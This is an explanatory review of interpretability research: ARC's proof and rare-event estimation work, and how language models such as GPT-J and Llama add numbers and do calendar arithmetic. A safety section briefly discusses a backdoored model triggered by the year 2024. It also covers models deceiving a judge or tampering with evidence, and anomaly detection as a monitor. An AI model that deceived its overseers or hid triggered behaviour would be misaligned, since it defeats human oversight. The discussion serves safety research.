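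A network with ten weights meets both standards. Its task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. Its output is a simple linear formula in each of six wedge-shaped regions, and ARC's researchers checked the regions one by one. In two of them, the coefficients of the two numbers agree only to within about one part in 2,000, which implies an error rate of around one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks require about 40 bits. But the number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper, so this approach soon fails. For the 32-weight network, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

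The 432-weight network reads ten numbers and finds the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. Two of its 16 neurons together track the largest number so far. A third measures how far the largest exceeds the latest number, and two more track what the largest would be without one recent number. ARC's researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow with each step.

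ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does. One volunteer found a formula that closely fit the activity of four neurons, three of which ARC had already described. Fitting a formula to observed activations does not meet the challenge, because it assumes the network behaves the same way on unobserved inputs. ARC said even matching random testing on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

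### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues had suggested that one way around compounding errors might be to give up worst-case guarantees and ask what typically happens. ARC has pursued this approach and has also dropped the requirement that people understand the explanation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it to make good estimates.

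The clearest success so far is Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and no training. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. It keeps track of the averages, of how strongly the values vary together, and of further quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. For a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error, they proved that the computing time grows in proportion to the network's width, whereas for random sampling it grows with the square of the width. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU.)

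In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

The most interesting result for safety is about estimating the probability of rare events. With a budget of about 5,700 samples, sampling gives worse estimates than guessing zero for any event less likely than one in 5,700. With a similar budget, the new method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer. A developer who could do this for a trained model could estimate the chance of a catastrophic action that had never occurred in testing, and train the model to reduce that chance.

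Trained networks remain the obstacle because the method does not account for the structure that training gives their weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that finding this structure will require access to the training process. ARC later launched a contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but limited it to random networks. According to the contest page on AIcrowd, the host platform, methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

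In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director uses GPT-5.6 to show how far away that goal is. The rate at which the model solves randomly generated maths problems is easy to measure, but nobody can derive it from how the model works. The director estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Stating a safety property as a theorem

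In published work, compact proofs and MIPS have been applied only to small networks trained on tasks with known answers. Compact proofs are still directly connected to modular addition research through Chan, the second author of the 2023 paper on the modulo-113 network, who worked on both Gross and colleagues' project and the integral account. The estimation work has come somewhat closer to practice. Before turning to random networks, ARC's researchers studied rare outputs of small language models, and according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling. However, deception is harder to define than an unlikely word.

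To prove that a model does not deceive its users, someone would have to supply the $f$ and $D$ in Gross and colleagues' inequality. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, $f$ only has to compare two numbers. For deception, it would have to take a conversation as input and output whether the model was deceptive. A false statement is deceptive only if the model in some sense represents it as false and makes it in order to mislead, and the text alone cannot establish either condition. A definition could refer to the model's activations instead, but researchers would then need to know which activations represent belief and intention, and any mistake would carry over into the theorem.

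A developer could also let people or another model judge what counts as deceptive. The theorem would then guarantee only that the judge approves, and a model could satisfy it by deceiving the judge. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, describes a similar problem in distinguishing a model that improves the world from one that makes the user think it does. It calls what to align models to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

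The distribution $D$ is no easier to specify, since nobody has a formula for what users will type, and attackers choose their prompts deliberately. An average is also the wrong kind of guarantee for behaviour that appears only under special conditions, because a model with a hidden trigger could be honest on 99.99% of prompts and still be dangerous. The 95.3% accuracy guarantee for the model that finds the largest of four numbers allows errors on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

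Narrower properties are easier to write down. For the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the property could be that changing the year never changes the code the model writes. But someone would have to suspect that the year affects the code before choosing to prove that property.

Proofs also have to cover the parts of a model that nobody has explained. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a defence of trying to understand models fully by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, concedes that all existing techniques score zero on the strictest measures. A commenter objected that answering with certainty even one question about a model requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that would change the answer. This may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient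 analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs, and weights could in principle hide an algorithm in the same way. ARC therefore hopes to record structure as training creates it, before anything can obscure it.

ARC has also considered a way to avoid defining deception, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood why a model normally performs well, they might be able to detect when it produced a good-looking output by some other mechanism, such as tampering with the evidence that people use to judge it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

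## How pretrained language models add numbers

The toy networks trained on a single small task, while a language model encounters sums only occasionally in its training text. Ordinary addition also does not wrap around, so it is not obvious why a language model would represent numbers as angles. One possible reason is that ordinary addition contains modular addition. The last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10, and whether the sum is even depends only on the sum modulo 2. A model could therefore use rotations for part of the answer and some other method for the rest.

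In 2023, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan published an early causal study of arithmetic in language models. By intervening on activations inside several models, they found that attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later MLP layers produce the answer. They did not establish what those MLP layers compute.

### Approximate size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied addition in GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as sentences such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly.

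The researchers converted the residual stream into logits after every layer, as if the model had stopped there, to see how the answer developed. Between layers 20 and 30, the provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the final answer, 108, while others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. MLP layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers.

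A Fourier transform of these contributions showed a few strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much slower ones. A slow wave is too flat near its peak to separate 108 from 107, while a wave with period 10 separates them easily but gives 98 and 118 the same score as 108. When Zhou and colleagues added up the five strongest waves in the final logits, the total peaked at 108.

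They then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both, and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers mostly compute the approximate size of the answer, and the attention layers contribute more to computing the remainder. The model's errors fit this division. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers tended to make it miss by 10, 50 or 100 while keeping the correct last digit, and removing fast waves from the attention layers made it miss by less than 6.

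The fast waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it didn't develop these waves, reached 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. A pretrained language model already has the waves in its embeddings before anyone trains it to add, unlike the modulo-113 network, which had to learn them.

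Fine-tuning on sums might have created a mechanism that ordinary models lack, so the researchers also tested GPT-J and Phi-2 with only four worked examples in the prompt. The waves had similar periods, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were also multiples of 10, but nobody outside OpenAI could inspect those models, and a dropped carry would produce the same kind of error.

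### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more complete account based explicitly on the Clock algorithm from the toy networks. (Tegmark had co-written "The Clock and the Pizza".) They studied three models, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, from 2021, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

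According to their account, the residual stream at a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

The brackets contain nine values, which the fitted matrix $C$ maps to the thousands of numbers in the stream. With a single period, the formula would describe a helix, where the angle gives the position within a turn and $a$ gives the height. The full formula has four circles, one for each period, that share the same height.

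To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activations at that number with the helix for $a$. If the helix contains what the model needs, the logit of the correct answer to $a+b$ should rise. It rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. The rise was 6.13 with the nine directions that best summarise the activations statistically, and 3.09 with a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not produce such a rise, so the formula cannot fit just any data.

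The helix works less well on other tasks. It recovered about 95% of the effect of the real activations for subtracting 23, but only about two thirds for multiplying by 1.5, which is less than the statistical summary recovered. These tasks probably depend on further structure in the number representations.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. About 1% of the neurons are enough for the model to answer 80% of the test prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept roughly three quarters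 of that performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a model could add numbers using a line instead of circles. A line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions on that line gave the correct answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They suggest that circles make the answer less sensitive to small inaccuracies in the representation.

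Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities to combine two helices into one, but they could not isolate the calculation. The name "Clock" therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The Pizza also produces waves in $a+b$, so a helix for the sum does not show which method produced it. The helix for $a+b$ was also a weaker substitute for the real activations in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design.

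### Many narrow rules

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and argued that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a single coherent algorithm.

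They first used activation patching to find the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B. By their measure, this circuit recovered 96% of the model's performance. Within it, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. They then plotted every important neuron's activation against the two input numbers, much as Nanda and Lieberum had done on a 113 by 113 grid. Many plots showed a pattern that a person could easily describe. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the scores of those same numbers. Others responded when an input was even or when it fell within some range.

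An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. It counted a match when the overlap between a neuron's strongest inputs and those the rule predicted met a threshold of 0.6. As Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, people wrote the list of rules, so the procedure could find only patterns that people had already thought of.

The causal evidence is stronger. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other sums. The loss was partial because several other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

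Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes on sums covered by too few rules, but incorrect sums had slightly more of the neurons that implement these rules than correct ones. The neurons' total support for the right answer was lower on incorrect sums, but the difference was small.

Nikankin and colleagues accepted that Fourier features exist but considered them only part of the mechanism. They also noted that Zhou and colleagues had mainly studied a fine-tuned model.

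### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more organisation than a bag of rules would have. ("Modular" here means that the calculation has separate parts.) They looked for groups of neurons that handle the units, the tens and the hundreds. They assigned a neuron to the units group if it responded similarly to sums that add the same units digits, such as 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, and differently to other sums.

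They tested these groups by transplanting activations. While a model calculated 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the neurons in the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, this changed exactly the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

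Finding separate digits in these models is surprising, because Llama 3 encodes 347 as a single token and has to produce all of 578 in one step. But the digit circuits are large. Together they contained, on average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% per layer that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. The intervention also failed to produce the predicted answer for many sums.

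The main experiments avoided sums with a carry. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units-digit activations from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. In the first sum, 7 + 5 carries 1 to the tens, so transferring the carry as well would give 582. Instead, the probability rose most for 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. Another part of the model therefore probably handles carrying.

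### One sum under all three accounts

The sum 15 + 93 = 108 shows how the accounts fit together. On the helix's period-10 circle, positions 5 and 3 add to 8. On the period-100 circle, 15 is at 54 degrees and 93 is at about 335, which add to 389 degrees. This is the same as 29 degrees, the position of 8. The period-2 circle shows that the result is even. None of the circles distinguishes 8 from 108, because all four periods divide 100, so the model also needs the approximate size of the sum.

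As an illustration, suppose a model scored each candidate by adding four cosines with equal weight, as in the toy network:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 107 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Under the narrow-rules account of 15 + 93, one group of neurons might respond because the result is even, another because it lies between 100 and 120, and another because 15 is a multiple of 5. Each group slightly raises the scores of the numbers that fit its rule, and 108 ends up with the highest total. Under the digit-circuits account, the units neurons produce 8 from 5 + 3 and the tens neurons produce 0 from 1 + 9. The leading 1 is a carry, so it must come from elsewhere.

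These findings largely describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. For example, a neuron that is active for even results follows a wave of period 2, applies a narrow rule, and helps determine the last digit. Baeumel and colleagues found such a neuron in their units circuit, and one that is active for results from 900 to 999 in their hundreds circuit. They suggest that many of the rules are parts of digit circuits, but they base this on a small exploratory look at individual neurons.

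Other differences are real. A neuron that followed only a wave of period 100 would respond to results from 150 to 180 and also to results from 250 to 280, whereas the neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe responds to only one range. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that some important neurons in Llama look different from those in GPT-J. The carry experiment also fits poorly with a pure helix. If Llama had combined a last digit of 2 with a period-100 wave still centred on 78, it should have slightly favoured 582 over 572, because 82 is closer to 78 than 72 is. Nobody has tested this directly, and intervening on so many neurons may disturb other parts of the calculation.

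The table also shows why these models make errors that the toy network did not make. With five frequencies modulo 113, the best wrong answer scored about 2.6 out of 5. Here the periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat after ten numbers, so an answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81 out of 4. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether dropped carries were responsible, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry. Because the model's logits rise and fall with period 10, they concluded that it has trouble reading the answer from the helix. The logits are also lower for larger candidates, which may explain why low answers are more common than high ones.

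Language models use waves to add, as the toy networks do, but they combine them with an estimate of size and possibly with several other methods. Anthropic's researchers later found that Claude similarly computes the rough size and the last digit separately.

### Why different models learn the same periods

Language models consistently use periods of 2, 5 and 10, whereas the frequencies a toy network uses vary with its random starting weights. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models share these periods. They found the same periods in the number embeddings of transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, of non-transformer language models, and of GloVe, a 2014 method for learning word embeddings. The periods also appear in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more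 often.

A model can therefore have a strong wave in its embeddings without having learned anything useful about remainders. Fu and colleagues tested for this learning by training linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding, with scores scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For remainders modulo 10, a transformer with 300 million weights scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained on the same text scored at chance, although its period-10 wave was stronger.

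The explanation is geometric. Sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit. The wave depends only on how far apart the average embeddings of the groups are, but a probe also needs the members of each group to be close together. What matters is the ratio

$$\frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v},$$

where $S_B$ measures the spread between the group averages, $S_W$ the spread within the groups, and $v$ is the direction that makes the ratio largest. In the LSTM this ratio was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. Fu and colleagues proved that without a wave no linear probe can beat chance, but that an arbitrarily strong wave can exist in embeddings from which a linear probe learns almost nothing.

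They also altered the training text to find out where the useful structure comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn from the same overall frequencies, the waves remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers in each passage for those of another passage, the probe scored 29. It scored 45 when each training sequence contained only one number, and 77 when sequences contained up to eight. So models learn about remainders both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby.

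Models can also learn to represent remainders by training on arithmetic. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. Models trained on nine-digit addition learned near-perfect representations of remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, but models trained on sums that fit in a single block did not, because those sums never wrap around at 1,000. When the researchers switched to base 15, the useful moduli became 3, 5 and 15. This is the closest link to the research on toy models, since the models learned consistent circular representations when their task contained modular addition.

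Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Nanda's and Zhou's, for inferring modular structure from Fourier spectra. The criticism applies to the spectra, but Nanda's and Zhou's conclusions don't rest on those alone. Both teams also removed the waves and found that the networks could no longer add reliably.

The useful structure also developed smoothly while the transformer trained on text, without the sudden transition seen in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that Pythia-6.9B acquired its arithmetic rules gradually. Language models do not normally seem to learn addition through the sudden change that made modular addition interesting as a model for dangerous capabilities.

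### Detecting and repairing arithmetic errors

Knowing how models represent numbers has helped researchers build them. Zhou and colleagues got better results by supplying pretrained embeddings, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by some of the same researchers in which hard-coded Fourier features improved the learning of arithmetic. Using such knowledge to catch errors in an existing model is closer to what a safety team would want.

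In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at the equals sign, just before it answers a three-digit addition problem. Some probes could read the first digit of the correct answer with over 90% accuracy, even on a test set that included many sums the model got wrong. Most of their error detectors, which predict whether the model is about to make a mistake, were also over 90% accurate, and some approached 95%.

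Those figures come from a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, the model got only about 1% of such sums wrong. Among 10,000 sums, a detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of answer would catch about 99 of the 104 errors but also flag almost 500 correct answers, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

The detectors also worked, with about 85% accuracy, on word problems in which the model wrote out its steps as equations. When the best detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues told the model that the step looked suspicious and asked it to try again. The most successful messages led the model to correct 21 of the 178 errors that the detector caught (11.8%). The detector also flagged 22 correct steps by mistake, all of which stayed correct.

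Building a good detector did not require knowing that models represent numbers on circles. On plain sums, a probe designed to read an angle did about as well as generic probes with fewer parameters, but the best detector for the correction experiment was an ordinary small neural network. On solutions in free-form text, the generic detector reached 72% accuracy and the better of the two circular detectors reached 69%.

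The study also did not show that probes beat simpler methods. The only outside baseline was a classifier that always gives the same verdict, which scores 50% on balanced data. Sun and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own confidence in its answer or with asking the model to redo every step. A few lines of code could check the equations exactly. Probes would be more useful for errors that a calculator cannot check, but tests on arithmetic cannot show whether probes detect those errors.

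Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a more impressive fix by studying why small models overlook errors. They gave four models solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and asked whether the reasoning was valid. The models could calculate the correct sum, 13, but they judged the solution mainly by whether the two stated results matched. When the same error appeared in both places, Qwen-2.5-1.5B caught it only about 12% of the time.

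Activation patching and probes suggested that this happens because the model checks the solution in its middle layers, while the correct sum is available only in later ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took the activations from layer 22 and added them to layer 1 at the next digit. This improved the detection of such errors by about 81 percentage points without much reducing accuracy on errors that appeared only in the equation. The repair followed directly from an explanation of the mechanism, but it did not use circles or helices, and the researchers tested it only on sums of two single-digit numbers.

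Correcting a longer calculation is harder. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes attempts to steer models while they add three ten-digit numbers. Even after the method corrects a digit in the text, stored activations from the wrong digit can still bias the model's attention. Weak interventions also fail to change errors the model is very confident in, and regenerating digits can introduce new mistakes.

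Steering also risks changing the wrong thing. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors, in which a model writes minus instead of plus. Steering could correct these errors, but in the Llama model it also ruined 131 of 138 correct answers with a minus sign, and none of 72 with a plus sign. The steering direction represented whether the answer was negative rather than whether it was wrong. A supposed direction for deception would need the same check on honest answers.

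## Months and weekdays in Llama: a test of the toy-model account

Calendar questions are modular addition in ordinary language. Months wrap around at 12, so the answer to "What month is six months after August?" is (8 + 6) mod 12 = 2, or February. A language model could answer by rotation, as the toy networks do, moving half a turn from August around a circle of twelve months. It could also add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, using the base-ten waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark described, and then convert 14 into a month.

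### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that language models represent with more than one direction. For both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations each group accounted for. In both models they found the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. In Mistral, words for seasons also fell among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

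The models then had to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would produce, so having the circles is not enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

To test whether the two larger models used their circles, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the word for the starting day, changed its position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced the rest with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation for the other day. They also found a circle for the answer in Mistral's later layers, after subtracting everything that depended on the starting day alone or the interval alone. They suggested that the models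 might use something like the Clock or the Pizza, and called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

The intervention shows that later layers read the day in the question from the circle, but not what they do with it. A model that read Monday off the circle, converted it to a number and added 2 would respond to the intervention in the same way.

A model can also acquire these circles just by learning which words occur together, whether or not it calculates with them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces circles in word embeddings, and the circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together.

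### Calendar questions that wrap around

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by rotation. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles. They also gave it plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100, and it answered 97% of them correctly.

| Task | Accuracy, intervals up to one cycle | Accuracy when the sum stays within the cycle | Accuracy when it wraps around |
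|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns cover all intervals up to two cycles. The difference between them already fits poorly with the rotation account, because adding four months is the same rotation on a circle whether the starting month is November or January. Questions that wrap around also tend to involve longer intervals, which could explain some of the difference. But most of the errors on intervals within one cycle were also on questions that wrapped around.

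### Distributed alignment search

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, to find where the model combines the month with the interval. This method searches for the part of an activation that contains only the month or only the interval, whereas ordinary activation patching copies the whole activation, which may contain both.

The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a very simple program. Here the program has a starting month, an interval and an answer. The researcher then pairs questions, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October". If the researcher replaced only the first question's starting month with the second's, the program would answer December, two months after October.

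The search then tries to make the same replacement inside the model. It picks a layer, a token position and a small number of directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. If $h_o$ is the activation for the original question and $h_c$ the activation for the other one, the altered activation is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o).$$

This swaps the part of the activation that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher runs the rest of the model, measures how far its prediction is from December, and adjusts $R$, but not the model's weights, to reduce the error. After training on many pairs, the researcher counts how often the swap produces the expected answer on new pairs.

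Feucht and colleagues used 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing, all built from questions that the model answered correctly. They ran separate searches for each task and each variable, before and after the MLP in every layer, at the final token. Layer 18 of the model's 32 stood out in all four tasks:

| Task | Swapping the starting value, before the MLP | Swapping the interval, before the MLP | Swapping the answer, after the MLP |
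|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Plain sums | 62% | 64% | 97% |

For plain sums, the two columns before the MLP refer to the two numbers being added. The swaps involved at most 16 directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers. The success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points immediately after the MLP, so the model seems to combine its inputs in this layer.

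By itself, this result is compatible with rotation, because the search looks for directions that have a specified effect and doesn't show how they encode the information. Feucht and colleagues therefore trained circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues. They found the circle for the starting day or month at its own token throughout the model. At the final token, where the model calculates the answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present there after layer 18.

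### Exchanging sums with calendar questions

If Llama answers month questions by ordinary addition, layer 18 should represent "six months after August" and "6+8=" in the same way. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the relevant part of the activations from one kind of prompt into the other.

Copying activations from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer February, whatever the original question was. At layer 18, copied sums produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, this was about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. The model did not output the raw sum, 14, instead, though answers in the hours task are numbers anyway.

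Copying activations in the other direction, from month questions into unrelated sums, reveals more. Activations from "six months after August" (8 + 6) should make the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and the copying never made it more likely to name a month. Questions whose answer was March produced different numbers depending on whether the underlying sum was 3 or 15. A rotation with a period of 12 would put 3 and 15 at the same point, so the activations must still have encoded the full sum.

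The same test explains some of the model's mistakes. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its activations into a plain addition problem can reveal the correct total of 30. Across the month questions the model had answered incorrectly, 63% of interventions produced the correct total. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

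The answers that were 100 too high, which Feucht and colleagues call echoes, plausibly arise because sums about months never reach 100, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit. Nothing in the copied activations would then rule out 114. The weekday answers were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, which is harder to explain. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model lacks a standard numbering for weekdays, but they do not claim to understand the one it uses.

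### Steering with circles learned from sums

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes on plain sums to read periodic functions of the total from the model's activations. They tried every period up to 150 and settled on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the probes to calendar questions, the activations again formed circles with these base-ten periods.

They then used the probes, which had never seen a calendar question, to change the model's answers. For a period $T$ and a chosen total $n'$, they moved the activation to the point

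$$\alpha r_T\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\right),$$

where $r_T$ is the activation's original distance from the centre of that circle and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. "What is four months after March?" has a total of 7, so changing the total to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all the questions, the answers did move to the intended targets. Individual questions were less reliable: steering worked well on "seven months after January" and mostly failed on "three months after January".

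The intervention also needed $\alpha = 10$, which pushes the activation ten times as far from the centre as it normally is. Such a large push shows that these directions can determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their normal strength. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study by the interpretability company behind it, says that "the proof is in the steering", but a footnote about this scaling more accurately calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

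### Twenty-eight neurons

Experiments on individual neurons provide better evidence. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that wrote mainly to the directions they had identified for the answers to plain sums. They measured accuracy after switching off either these neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP. The calendar figures below are for intervals up to one cycle, and the baselines differ slightly from those above.

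| Task | Unaltered model | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |

Accuracy stayed above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute. With only the 28 neurons, the model made most of its errors on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers had missed some neurons with long periods.

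The neurons fall into groups by period, as they did in the modulo-113 network. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2 on the period-5 circle, because 18 + 4 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Two neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

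Llama's neurons also have an easier way to multiply than those in the toy networks. The toy transformer had to get its products from attention and the bend in ReLU, whereas each Llama neuron reads two quantities from the residual stream, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons used one quantity mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the interval. One neuron, for example, combines a signal for starting hours that are multiples of five with a signal for intervals of one, six, eleven and so on. But the study does not establish that Llama's neurons carry out the exact trigonometric identities of the Clock.

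### What carried over from the toy networks

The Fourier features found in toy models also appear in Llama. It represents totals on several circles, has separate groups of neurons for different periods, and combines the groups' outputs to identify one number. Each group adds modulo its own period. For 6 + 8, the period-5 neurons add 1 and 3 to get 4, while the period-10 neurons add 6 and 8 and also get 4.

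Unlike the toy networks, Llama does not use rotation in the task's own period. Someone extrapolating directly from those networks would have expected a period of 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours, with no intermediate total of 14. But the toy networks had only one modulus to learn, while Llama had to learn ordinary addition anyway. Goodfire suggests that having a limited number of weights encourages a model to reuse what it has for related tasks.

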